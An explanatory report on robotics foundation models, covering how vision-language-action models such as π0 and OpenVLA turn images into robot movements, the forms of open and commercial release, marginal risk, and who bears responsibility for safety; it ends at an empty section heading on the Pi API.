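# How advanced robot AI spreads through open and commercial release, and who is responsible for its safety

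## What a robotics foundation model is and what it means to release one

A robotics foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on recordings from many robots, usually along with images and text from the web, so that people can adapt it to their own robots and tasks. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, excludes systems that only choose among ready-made skills instead of producing the movements themselves. The term dates from RT-2, a Google model from July 2023, and most robots from the companies that followed still use its basic architecture, according to Lee (2026) in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. World action models, a related family, start from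 a network that predicts video instead of one that handles language.

Developers give some robotics foundation models away, sell others as an online service and keep others for selected partners. How much that choice matters for safety depends on what the model does inside a robot and how much work the recipient still has to do.

### From a camera image to a moving arm

A two-armed robot on wheels is in a kitchen and has been told to "put the cup in the sink". One well-documented model for this sort of job is π0.5 ("pi oh five") from Physical Intelligence, a company co-founded by former Google roboticists. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe the whole path from the instruction to the robot's movements.

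Cameras on the robot's wrists and body supply images, and sensors in its joints supply the current position of the arms. These inputs and the instruction go into the backbone, a vision-language model trained on web images and text before it received any robot data. The backbone first outputs a short text naming the next subtask, such as "pick up the cup". A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the movement for that subtask by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and corrects them in ten steps into a usable path.

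These models are small by the standards of language models. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) introduced the earlier π0 model, whose backbone has 3 billion weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and whose action expert has 300 million. Each pass produces a chunk of 50 actions, which is one second of motion at 50 commands a second.

An action is a list of targets. For the π0.5 robots, it has 18 or 19 numbers, which cover the joints and grippers of both arms, the height of the torso and the speed of the wheels. Simple controllers then move the robot toward these targets. A controller compares the target with the measured position, drives the motor harder when the gap is larger, and damps the motion so that the joint does not overshoot. The model then receives new images and produces another chunk of actions, and the cycle repeats until the cup is in the sink.

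Black and colleagues put no trajectory planning or collision detection between the model and these controllers, so no later planning step catches a chunk of actions that would hit a wine glass or somebody's hand. Developers can add separate layers of safety checks, but someone has to build them, and they don't automatically come with the weights.

Other robots need more software to turn the model's output into movement. A humanoid, for example, has to keep its balance while it reaches. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report*, therefore used a separate whole-body motion tracker to carry out the movements when they ran their model on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The safety of such a robot depends on both pieces of software and on how well they work together.

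### Why the same weights behave differently on different robots

A robot model is harder to transfer to new hardware than a language model, which gives much the same answers on any computer that can run it. This is because what a robot model's output does depends on the robot's body. For example, the same joint angles put the gripper in a different place on an arm with longer links.

Lin and colleagues, who work at Horizon Robotics, demonstrated this with two arms, Piper and Piper-X, which have identical sensors and the same number of joint readings but different joint geometry. The input format does not identify which arm a model is driving. They trained several models on demonstrations of five tasks on Piper, then ran them on Piper-X. π0.5 averaged 17% task progress, while their own model, which also receives a description of the robot's joints and links, averaged 63%. This is a developer's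 comparison with a competitor, so the size of the gap deserves some caution, but the added description is a plausible cause.

The gripper's appearance matters too, because many robots carry a camera on the wrist and the gripper fills a large and constant part of its picture. Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026), in *Cloak*, argue that this change in appearance is the main obstacle to moving a model to a new gripper or hand, since standard geometry can correct for different joints but not for an unfamiliar picture. They hid the gripper from the model during training, and the resulting model worked on a five-fingered hand that was not in the training data, where the ordinary version did much worse. It's hard to say in general whether geometry or appearance is the bigger problem, because the Piper experiment kept the sensors the same and so mostly tested geometry, while the tasks in *Cloak* only required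 placing two fingertips accurately.

As a result, downloaded weights often do nothing useful at first. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on three robots that were new to the models. One of the robots was a familiar arm with a different gripper and wrist camera. Each model had 20 attempts at each of two tasks per robot, and none completed either task on any robot. One of the five, a version of π0.5 tuned for a particular arm and camera arrangement, had worked well on that arrangement.

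The usual remedy is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples for one robot or task. These examples, called demonstrations, are recordings of a person steering the robot through the task. Physical Intelligence found that 1 to 20 hours of demonstrations were enough for a variety of tasks. The broad training beforehand still matters. Black and colleagues explain in the π0 paper that carefully chosen demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them never learns to recover from one. The broad data contain many mistakes and recoveries but don't teach the model to work efficiently.

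The need for fine-tuning may be shrinking. Without it, the model that Zha and colleagues built succeeded in more than half of its attempts on the three new robots. *π0.7* (2026) reports that a later model in the Physical Intelligence series could perform some tasks on robots for which no one had recorded demonstrations of those tasks. But Zha and colleagues still needed demonstrations for harder jobs, such as hanging a roll of tape on a rack. Fine-tuning also does not always work. After training on the same humanoid demonstrations, the Horizon model averaged 70% progress on three tasks, while π0.5 averaged 11%.

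Fine-tuning matters for responsibility because whoever does it changes the model's weights, and the robot that later moves near people runs on the changed version. The original developer's tests cover only the original weights on the original robots.

### What a developer can release

"Releasing a model" can mean handing over quite different things. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, list weights, architecture, code and training data as parts that a developer can publish or withhold one by one. A robot adds some of its own:

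- The backbone, which often comes from another company and may already be public. π0 uses PaliGemma, an open vision-language model.
- The robot data, meaning the demonstrations. These take a great deal of human labour: π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of them.
- The training code, with which others can repeat or continue the training.
- The weights, saved as a file that engineers call a checkpoint. A developer may publish several, some general and some tuned to one robot.
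- The control software that connects the model's output to a particular robot's motors.
- The design of the robot itself, down to drawings and parts lists.

When Physical Intelligence (2025) released π0, it published the general weights, several tuned checkpoints, code for fine-tuning and example code for running the model on a few robots. It did not list its own demonstrations among the release's contents. The company also warned that the model "may or may not work for you", which is reasonable because models transfer poorly between robots.

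"Open source" is a loose label for most of these releases. Bateman and colleagues point out that open-source software has a strict definition, which requires a licence permitting nearly any use, and that many open models don't meet it. "Open weights" is the more exact term when anyone may download the weights, whether or not the data and code are also released.

### The forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts access to AI systems into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Five forms are enough to describe how robot models are released. They differ in who can run, inspect, change and withdraw the model.

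| Form of release | Who can run it | Who can inspect it | Who can alter it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | The developer | The developer; readers get the method and the reported results | The developer; others must rebuild it first | The developer, though the published method stays public |
| Trusted testers | The developer and chosen partners | Partners observe behaviour on their own robots, and more if the agreement allows | The developer, and partners within the agreement | The developer, by ending the agreement |
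| API access | Accepted customers, on the developer's computers | Customers observe outputs only | The developer; customers only through tools the developer offers | The developer, for everyone at once |
| Open weights | Anyone with a suitable computer and robot | Anyone can examine the weights; the data may stay private | Anyone | No one |
| Fully open release | Anyone with a suitable computer and robot | Anyone, including the data and training code | Anyone, up to training a new version from the start | No one |

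With API access (use over the internet, without receiving the weights), the robot sends its camera images to the developer and gets movement commands back. The developer can therefore see what customers are doing, refuse some uses, and replace a faulty model in one step. But if the service or the connection stops, the robot no longer receives commands. In trusted testing, the developer's control depends on where the model runs. The developer can immediately cut off a partner that only connects to its computers, but has to rely on a partner with a copy of the weights on its own robots to delete it.

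A developer that openly releases a model's weights loses much of its control over the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the properties of open release: broader access, more freedom to customise, use on one's own hardware, no way to rescind access, and little ability to monitor use. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer has trouble enforcing it against users it cannot observe. The company that hosts the download can stop offering it, but this does not affect existing copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats open-weight release as irreversible, and adds that users can more easily remove a model's safeguards when its weights are open.

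Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that if a developer discovers a dangerous fault after release, corrected weights help only the people who install them. They also cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards. The framework covers general-purpose AI rather than robots specifically, but most robot models need fine-tuning before they are useful.

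Robots look worse in one respect than the framework's main case, the largest open models. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power. The model that Zha and colleagues released runs 25 times a second on a single gaming graphics card, so the need for computing power does little to limit who can use a model of that size. The robot and the demonstrations are probably larger obstacles.

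Compared with releasing only the weights, a fully open release mainly lets outsiders learn more about the model, since they can already alter open weights. They need the training data to check what the model learned from and whether its test tasks were among the training examples. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) stresses that the benefits and risks of a release depend on exactly which combination of parts the developer publishes.

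### Marginal risk

The possibility that someone could do harm with a released model is a weak argument against releasing it, since someone could also do harm with a van. A more useful measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do by other available means. Kapoor and colleagues developed the idea for deliberate misuse of open models. Applying it means asking whether the same person could get the same result through a closed model's API, or with older technology that needs no such model.

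Someone who wants to send a small wheeled robot into an office to photograph documents can already do much of this with a remote-controlled toy that has a camera. An open robot model adds to the risk only if it makes more possible, for example by letting the robot open drawers or letting one person run twenty robots without steering any of them. Even then, open weights add little risk if a closed service would provide the same abilities to any paying customer without detecting the misuse.

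*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of a full analysis. The analyst specifies the threat, establishes the existing risk and the existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked past studies of seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and bioweapons, and found that most did not clearly assess the added risk. There is even less evidence for robots.

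The choice of baseline can determine how much a new model appears to add, and Bateman and colleagues leave open how to choose one. If five similar models are already free to download, a sixth adds almost nothing, but the same reasoning would have justified releasing the fifth. These small additions can amount to a large change over several years.

The original definition leaves out accidents, but they need the same comparisons. If a robot crushes a finger because its model controls a new gripper incorrectly, nobody has misused it. We can still ask whether a closed model would have been safer with that gripper, and whether an older industrial arm, repeating one fixed motion behind a fence, would have hurt anyone.

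### Who is in the chain

A robot involves five roles, so the distinction that Tse and colleagues mostly draw, between a model's developer and those who deploy it downstream, is too coarse. The model developer trains the weights and decides how to release them. The robot maker builds the body, including its motors, sensors and low-level controllers. The integrator combines the model, robot, tools and safety equipment into a working installation, and may also fine-tune the model. The operator, such as a warehouse company or a household, runs the installation from day to day. The bystander is anyone within the machine's reach who has none of the other roles, such as a visitor.

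One company or person can fill several of these roles. For example, a hobbyist might build an arm at home, download free weights and tune them on demonstrations recorded in an evening. The hobbyist is then the robot maker, integrator and operator, and the model's developer may never learn that the robot exists.

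## OpenVLA: rebuilding a closed Google model from shared data

In July 2023 Google DeepMind published a detailed paper about RT-2 but did not release the model's weights. Eleven months later, a team led by Stanford and Berkeley researchers released OpenVLA, a free model that used much the same method. In the team's tests, it outperformed RT-2-X, a version of RT-2 that Google had trained on more kinds of robots. The team could build OpenVLA largely because Google and dozens of other laboratories had since shared their robot data.

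### What Google published and what it kept

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) started from vision-language models that Google had already trained on web images and text, the largest with 55 billion weights. They trained these models further on a mix of web data and demonstrations that Google had collected with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as the two best earlier models. The web data let the robot use familiar motions in new ways, such as pushing a can onto a picture of a heart, but did not give it any new motions.

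The RT-2 paper explained the method well enough for others to follow, but few had the resources to do so. Brohan and colleagues noted that only a small number of suitable vision-language models were generally available, and hoped that more would become open. Robot demonstrations were scarce too. The largest RT-2 model was too big to run on a laboratory's own computer, so it ran in Google's cloud and sent the robot one to three commands a second.

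Google then helped to relieve the data shortage. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration that included Google DeepMind, pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 robotics laboratories and put them in one file format. The combined dataset had more than a million recorded episodes from 22 kinds of robot. Some differences between the datasets remained. For example, the collaborators did not align the robots' coordinate systems, so the same command can move two robots quite differently.

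The pooled data still helped. The collaborators trained RT-2-X on recordings from nine kinds of robot arm, then tested it on Google's robot with skills that appeared only in the recordings of a smaller arm, the WidowX. RT-2-X succeeded in 75.8% of attempts, compared with 27.3% for the original RT-2. When trained without the WidowX recordings, RT-2-X succeeded in 42.8%, which suggests that much of the gain came from those recordings.

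The collaboration released the dataset and RT-1-X, a small model with 35 million weights. RT-2-X, with 55 billion, stayed on Google's computers, and outside researchers could use it only with early access to an API.

### How a movement becomes a token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. RT-2 also represented a robot's movements as tokens, so a vision-language model could learn to control a robot the same way it had learned to answer questions about pictures.

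OpenVLA outputs seven numbers at each step: three to move the gripper, three to turn it, and one to open or close it. Each number can take any value within a range, but the model can only output tokens from a fixed list, so the developers divided each range into 256 bins and gave each bin a token.

Suppose 98% of the recorded commands to one wrist joint lie between −6.4 and +6.4 degrees. This range is 12.8 degrees wide, so each of the 256 bins covers 0.05 degrees. A command of +1.52 degrees is 7.92 degrees above the bottom of the range. Since 7.92 ÷ 0.05 = 158.4, the command falls into bin 158, counting from zero, and the model learns to output the token for that bin. When the robot runs, software converts the token to the middle of the bin, 1.525 degrees. The rounding error is 0.005 degrees here and at most 0.025 degrees for any command within the range.

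RT-2's bins covered everything from the smallest to the largest recorded command. In the example, stray commands of −64 and +64 degrees would make every bin ten times as wide and the control ten times as coarse. OpenVLA's bins cover only the 1st to 99th percentiles of recorded commands. This keeps the bins narrow, but the model can't output the rare larger movements.

The language model inside OpenVLA had only 100 spare tokens, so the team overwrote the 256 least used tokens in its vocabulary, as the RT-2 paper had already described. The method was easy to copy because it needs no new network parts and works with ordinary software for training language models. Many later models use other methods. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) contrasts OpenVLA's tokens with the continuous movements that π0 produces through its separate action expert.

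### Building OpenVLA

*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a model with 7 billion weights. Its backbone, Prismatic, combines Meta's language model Llama 2 with two image-processing networks whose weights were also free to download.

Open X-Embodiment had by then grown to more than 2 million episodes, and the team used 970,000 of them. It kept only single-arm tasks filmed by at least one camera not mounted on the robot, and gave more weight to datasets with varied tasks and scenes. Google's kitchen recordings made up 12.7% of the training mixture. RT-2 had learned from the same recordings, which Google shared even though it withheld the model's weights.

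Training took 14 days on 64 Nvidia A100 chips, or about 21,500 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $43,000, not counting earlier experiments and salaries. That is a lot for a student but not for a well-funded laboratory. The Toyota Research Institute provided much of the money and computing power.

The finished model could run on a single gaming graphics card at about six commands a second. Users could also fine-tune it, which Google's API did not allow with RT-2-X. The team fine-tuned it on a Franka arm, a common research robot, using 10 to 150 demonstrations per task. On six tabletop tasks, OpenVLA averaged 67.2% success, while the same backbone without the pooled robot data averaged 43.4%. Fine-tuning only 1.4% as many weights worked about as well as adjusting all of them and took 10 to 15 hours on one A100.

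### The comparison with RT-2-X

The team tested both models on two robots, starting each attempt from the same arrangement of objects. On a WidowX arm at a model kitchen sink, each model had ten attempts at each of 17 tasks, such as putting an eggplant into a pot. The team gave half a point for partial success on some of these tasks. On Google's wheeled robot, each model had five attempts at each of 12 tasks.

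| Robot | Attempts per model | RT-2-X | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX | 170 | 50.6% | 70.6% |
| Google robot | 60 | 78.3% | 85.0% |
| Both together | 230 | 57.8% | 74.3% |

OpenVLA's lead of 16.5 percentage points comes from pooling all 230 attempts, which gives the WidowX almost three times as much weight as the Google robot. On the Google robot, OpenVLA succeeded 51 times and RT-2-X 47 times, and the error ranges overlap, so the two models are best seen as equals there.

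Better training data plausibly explain much of OpenVLA's larger lead on the WidowX, so the lead does not show that a small model is better than a large one. OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 episodes and RT-2-X on 350,000, and the OpenVLA team had also removed all-zero commands from the WidowX recordings. RT-2-X was slightly ahead on the four WidowX tasks with new kinds of objects or instructions, scoring 15.5 points out of 40 against 14.5. The team had expected this because Google's model had more training on web data.

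Google gave the OpenVLA team access to RT-2-X for the tests, and some team members had worked at Google DeepMind. A group without these connections might have needed longer to build a comparable model. Still, OpenVLA appeared only eight months after RT-2-X, so withholding the weights gave Google a fairly short lead over free models on tasks like those tested.

Many later projects used OpenVLA as their starting point, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). One of these, OpenVLA-OFT, changed how the model produces its actions. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, the original scored 76.5% and OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1%, according to *A1* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

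### Why a backbone is hard to replace

OpenVLA published its robot data and training code, but Llama 2 and the two image networks in its backbone were available only as weights. Outsiders could therefore repeat the robot training but not the training of those three models.

RT-2-X depends heavily on its backbone's web training. O'Neill and colleagues found that a 5-billion-weight version scored 49% and 47% on two tests with a web-trained backbone, but 0% and 1% without any prior web training.

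In *VLA Foundry*, Mercat, Keh and colleagues (2026) carried out every stage of training at the Toyota Research Institute. They trained a language model with 1.2 billion weights on public text, then taught a copy saved after 800 billion tokens to describe images, using 200 million captioned examples. Finally, they added a network that produces movements and trained the combined model on about 54,600 robot demonstrations, most of them from real robots.

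They compared their models with LBM, the institute's own earlier closed model, on 16 simulated tabletop tasks that had also appeared in training. The evaluation budget was 200 runs. The only version to match LBM was a from-scratch model trained only on the simulated demonstrations, and the statistical test found no difference between the two in overall success. Another from-scratch model, trained on both real and simulated demonstrations, did worst of the four models.

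The best of the four used Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba with open weights, in place of the home-made backbone. It beat both LBM and the simulation-only model by about 23 percentage points on average. It had the same robot data and movement network design as the weakest model, so the backbone is the likely reason for its better results, although it is also somewhat larger. The home-made language model was certainly weak, as the copy used scored 26.0% on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%.

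Mercat and colleagues tested none of these models on a real robot. They also ran the comparison with LBM on a closed version of the simulator, so outsiders can't repeat it exactly. A public version exists, but the Toyota models they ran on both versions did worse overall on the public one. The release does not cover safety or failure detection.

### Why public robot data fall short

Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue in *MolmoAct2* that the large public robot datasets, even combined, are not enough to train a model that people can use outside the laboratory. The quality of Open X-Embodiment varies widely. DROID, a large dataset for the Franka arm, contains idle stretches and failed attempts. Hobbyists' recordings sometimes have a placeholder such as "lerobot_test" instead of an instruction. There were also no good public recordings of the two-armed robot the team wanted to use.

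The team's main institution, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), therefore made its own. *MolmoAct 2* (2026) presents more than 720 hours of demonstrations in which a pair of YAM arms does tasks such as folding towels and scanning groceries. Ai2's previous model had 22 hours of in-house recordings. Ai2 released the weights for MolmoAct 2 and the two-armed dataset on 5 May 2026, and the full code and training data on 28 May. By then, users had downloaded the files more than 400,000 times.

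Ai2 also had to replace FAST, a Physical Intelligence tool that compresses a stretch of movement into a short string of tokens. Physical Intelligence had published the tool but not the data used to train it, so Ai2 trained an open version on its own collection of robot data.

Ai2 tested MolmoAct 2 on a Franka arm, giving it 15 attempts at each of five tasks without task-specific fine-tuning. It averaged 87.1%, compared with 45.2% for π0.5. Ai2 also paid Cortex AI, a robotics data and evaluation company, to compare five models after fine-tuning them on eight two-armed tasks. MolmoAct 2 came first, averaging 0.51, ahead of OpenVLA-OFT with 0.36 and π0.5 with 0.32. This comparison is better evidence than a developer's own test, but it isn't fully independent, because Cortex AI helped prepare the training data and is listed among the paper's affiliations.

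MolmoAct 2 carries out each chunk of 10 to 30 movements without processing new camera images, which is a safety weakness because it can't adjust if the arm bumps into something halfway through. Without further training, it works on only three types of robot.

The developers of A1, at Sun Yat-sen University and two partner institutions, also found public data insufficient. They used six public datasets but added 15,951 recordings from their own robots. Zhang and colleagues explain that models trained only on public data often did much worse on these robots, which had different cameras and controls. Public data can still be a workable starting point. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) describes a model built on a Qwen3-VL backbone whose initial robot training used only Open X-Embodiment.

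### Rerunning a recipe and matching a capability

"Reproducing a model" can mean training again with the same data, code and starting weights to get nearly the same model, or building a model that performs as well by any method. OpenVLA reproduced RT-2-X only in the second sense, matching it on the team's tests with a different backbone and a different selection of data.

A1 shows that publishing how a model was made doesn't guarantee a leading model. Its developers set out to publish everything needed to reproduce it, including training code, data-processing scripts, intermediate checkpoints and test scripts, although the paper is unclear about whether this includes the 15,951 in-house recordings. On RoboChallenge, a set of 30 tasks on real robots, A1 had an average success rate of 29.00%, sixth of the nine models listed. The best scored 62.00%. π0 scored 28.33%, and if each task had ten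 runs, as the round scores suggest, A1 beat it by two successes in 300 runs.

A1 did much better on other tests, scoring 96.6% on LIBERO and 56.7% in its developers' own trials on real robots, which gave it ten attempts per task. Whether an open model appears to match a closed one therefore depends heavily on which test is used.

Toyota's most capable model is harder to reproduce than its simulation-only model. The institute explains how to download the simulated demonstrations, so outsiders can largely reproduce the simulation-only model, though web links to some of its captioned training images no longer work. The stronger Qwen3-VL version also learned from 47,000 real demonstrations, which those instructions don't cover, and started from a backbone that Toyota did not train.

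A shortage of robot data seems to have been the most common obstacle across these projects. OpenVLA was not possible until the pooled dataset became available, while MolmoAct 2 and A1 required their developers to record more data. The backbone was the main limit for Toyota's from-scratch model. Undisclosed methods mattered less, because the RT-2 paper had already explained how to turn movements into tokens, and even with FAST the missing part was data. Limited computing power did not prevent any of these projects, but it restricted what the teams could learn from them. The OpenVLA team, for instance, did not have enough to test how much the size of the backbone matters.

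A model as capable as Google's is enough for someone who only wants a capable robot, but having the training data and code as well would help an investigator find out why a robot closed its gripper on a hand. With OpenVLA, the investigator could search the robot training data for similar scenes and retrain the model without them, but could not check the data used to train Llama 2, the language model OpenVLA is built on.

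## Physical Intelligence: from free weights to a paid service

Physical Intelligence does not sell robots, so its models are its main product. It still released the weights of its first two models for free, π0 three months after announcing it and π0.5 after about five months. By August 2026 it had not published the weights of either of the two later generations. On 13 October 2026 it opened the Pi API, a cloud service that lets other businesses train and run its latest models without receiving the weights.

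### Two free models, then none

| Model | Announced | Weights free to download |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 31 October 2024 | 4 February 2025 |
| π0.5 | 22 April 2025 | September 2025 |
| π0.6 and π*0.6 | In use by February 2026 | Not by August 2026 |
| π0.7 | 16 April 2026 | Not by August 2026 |

Physical Intelligence distributes its free models through openpi, a public code repository. The company's update notes there date the π0.5 weights to September 2025, and in June 2026 they still listed nothing newer. Hugging Face's *pi0.5 base* documents a user's conversion of π0.5 to another format. In August 2026 that user listed only π0 and π0.5 checkpoints in the company's public storage.

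The π0.5 release was also incomplete. LeRobot's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, the documentation for a version that runs in Hugging Face's robotics software, lists several parts that Physical Intelligence held back, including the prediction of subtasks such as "pick up the cup". The downloaded model can produce the movements, but users have to supply the subtasks another way, such as by typing them in or connecting a separate language model.

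### How π0 turns noise into movement

When π0 came out, it was far better than earlier free models at long, fiddly jobs, at least in its developer's tests. Black and colleagues scored several models from 0 to 1 on five tasks, including clearing a table, folding shirts and bagging groceries, with partial credit for unfinished work. π0 averaged 0.88. OpenVLA scored zero on all five, and a version limited to one type of arm scored 0.34 on the easiest task and zero on the two others it attempted. The comparison was hard for OpenVLA because Physical Intelligence used its own tasks and robots, and OpenVLA's developers had mostly tested single steps.

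OpenVLA outputs its tokens one after another. But fusheng-ji points out in *From π0 to π0.7* that an arm needs smooth, rapid control while objects slip and new camera images keep arriving. π0 instead uses flow matching, which is related to the diffusion methods behind many image generators, to produce a whole chunk of movements at once.

In the standard form of flow matching, each training step starts with a chunk of movements A from a demonstration, together with the robot's inputs at that moment, o (the camera images, joint positions and instruction). The training software draws a chunk of random numbers ε of the same size, picks a number τ between 0 and 1, and blends the movements with the noise:

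x = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The network receives x, τ and o and outputs a velocity v, which gives the direction and speed at which each number in the chunk should change. A straight path from the noise to the demonstration has the constant velocity A − ε, so training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = E ‖v(x, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

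E stands for the average over many demonstrations, random draws and values of τ.

Suppose a gripper has to reach past a wine glass, and one number gives its sideways position. The glass is at 0, and the gripper can pass safely at −1 on the left or +1 on the right. Half the people who recorded demonstrations went left and half went right. In one training step, the software might pick a demonstration at +1, a random number of −0.6 and τ = 0.3. The blend is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.6) = −0.12, and the correct velocity is 1 − (−0.6) = 1.6. If the network outputs 1.0, the squared error is 0.36, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

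The same blend of −0.12 could also have come from a demonstration on the left and a different random number. The network therefore learns the average velocity for each combination of x and τ. If the random numbers follow a standard bell curve, this average has an exact formula:

v = (m − x) / (1 − τ), where m = tanh(τx / (1 − τ)²)

Here m is the average endpoint of all the demonstrations that could have produced x, weighted by how likely each is.

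When the robot runs, there is no demonstration to blend in. The software draws a random number, asks the network for a velocity, moves the number a tenth of the way along it, and repeats this ten times. This is what happens with a perfectly trained network and a starting number of 0.5:

| τ | Number | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | −0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | −0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | −0.21 |
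| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 1.57 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | – |

The number first drifts toward the middle, because at small τ its position is a poor guide to which side it will end on. It then turns and ends at +1, safely to the right. A start at −0.5 would have ended at −1. The gripper stays still during all ten steps and moves only once its controller receives the final number.

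A simpler network trained with the same squared error to predict the position directly would output the average of left and right, which is 0, and the robot would hit the glass. OpenVLA's tokens also avoid this problem, since the model can give high probability to two separate bins, but it has to produce the tokens one at a time. Flow matching instead adjusts all 900 numbers together, for 50 actions of 18 numbers each.

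Because the starting noise is random, a robot may move differently the next time it faces exactly the same scene. A safety tester who watches it pass the glass once on the right doesn't learn how it passes on the left.

Physical Intelligence also released π0-FAST, which outputs compressed tokens instead. The company found that this model followed instructions somewhat better but needed four to five times as much computation to run.

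### What others built from the downloads

The company estimates that fine-tuning takes 1 to 20 hours of demonstrations, at most 0.2% of the roughly 10,000 hours used to train π0. Users of some common robots could skip this step because the release included versions already tuned for ALOHA, a low-cost pair of arms, and for the Franka arm in the setup used for the DROID dataset. Researchers at institutions including the University of Montreal and KAIST in South Korea ran the Franka versions in rooms that were not in the training data.

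Hardware was a bigger obstacle to fine-tuning the model than to running it. According to RepoPilot's automatic summary of the repository, running a model takes 8 GB of memory and fine-tuning all of its weights takes 70 GB. Many gaming graphics cards have 8 GB, but 70 GB generally requires a data-centre chip.

Other organisations soon adapted the models to their own software and hardware. On the day of the release, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, had a version of π0 ready for PyTorch, a popular programming framework. Physical Intelligence added its own PyTorch support seven months later. Intel's *Release Notes* for its 2026 robotics software describe a version of π0.5 for the graphics processors built into Intel chips, with a conversion script and examples for ALOHA. Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor* is a step-by-step guide to running the model on one of Nvidia's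 computers for robots.

Outsiders have also tried to go beyond the free models. One project on GitHub, *openpi (pi0.6 Custom Version)*, modifies the openpi code and draws on the π0.5 and π0.6 papers. Its list of models still ends with π0.5, though, so it isn't evidence that anyone outside the company has matched π0.6.

Multiverse Computing, a company that compresses AI models, released a smaller version of π0.5 called Ash on 4 December 2026. π0.5 has about 3.6 billion weights. Even at two bytes each, they take up about 7.2 GB, which leaves little room for anything else on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano Super, an 8 GB computer small enough to fit inside a robot. Multiverse shrank the model by about 60%, and Ash's two versions both run on that computer. According to Barlark's *Ash Fits on the Robot. The Benchmark Lead Is Mostly Homework* (2026), an article on an AI-written news site, they need about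 2.9 GB and produce roughly four chunks a second. らぼまる's *Multiverse Computing、Ash公開 エッジPC動作、推論高速化* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that the weights are on Hugging Face.

Multiverse compared Ash with π0.5 in three sets of simulated tasks. EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026) gives these success rates:

| Simulated test | π0.5 | Ash |
|---|---|---|
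| Nine household tasks from Ai2 | 20.5% | 30.8% |
| 120 tabletop tasks from Nvidia | 30.6% | 41.8% |
| 20 groups of tasks with altered scenes and instructions | 53.7% | 58.1% |

Multiverse attributes most of the compressed model's improvement on the household tasks in the table to additional training data, not to its smaller size. Barlark reports that a full-size π0.5 with further training on simulated data scored 29.9% on those tasks, and that on the altered scenes a compressed model without the last round of fine-tuning scored 53.9%. Compression seems to have reduced performance very little, which is an important result for anyone who wants to run the model without a large computer.

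The scores are probably a little high, because Multiverse ran all the tests and used benchmark results to choose which checkpoints to release. None of the tests used a real robot. Before Ash, the PyTorch team had already run the original on the 8 GB computer with a custom setup.

### What the company kept

The private models better handle the problems that make free models hard to use. Physical Intelligence (2026) published results from two partners that used π0.6 at customers' sites. Weave, which folds laundry with robots in a San Francisco laundromat, needed fewer human interventions with π0.6 than with π0.5. Ultra, which packs online orders, ran a robot for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff helping when the model got stuck. The partners wrote these accounts for Physical Intelligence's own website, so they are unlikely to cover failures in detail.

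Weave's results improved again when Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the broad initial training instead of using them only for fine-tuning. Runs of repeated missed grasps fell by 42% and interventions by 50%. Someone with the free weights can't easily do the same, because repeating the initial training would require Physical Intelligence's private demonstrations.

π*0.6 learned from its own attempts through a method that the company named Recap, a form of reinforcement learning. Its developers made a separate specialist for each job, such as folding laundry or making espresso. *π0.7* reports that a single general model then matched these specialists' success rates, partly by learning from recordings that they had produced.

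π0.7 also needs less from its users. When the company's researchers told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it managed only part of the job, but it did much better when they talked it through the steps. They had recorded no demonstrations of the task, and a long search of the training data found only a few loosely similar episodes. In another test, π0.7 folded shirts with two industrial arms for which the company had no laundry recordings. It succeeded about as often as expert human operators who were steering those arms through the task for the first time, and who had an average of 375 hours of experience. If such results hold up elsewhere, π0.7 would spare its users much of the work of collecting demonstrations.

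Physical Intelligence's Recap training method has spread to another company even though the weights were kept private. *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？* ("Has embodied AI reached its API moment too?"; Li, 2026) describes a service from the Chinese company Dexmal that has offered Recap training on Dexmal's own base model since 3 November 2026. The service trains a second model to score every frame of a robot's recorded attempts, then uses the scores to improve the model that controls the robot, so even failed attempts become useful training data.

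### How the Pi API works

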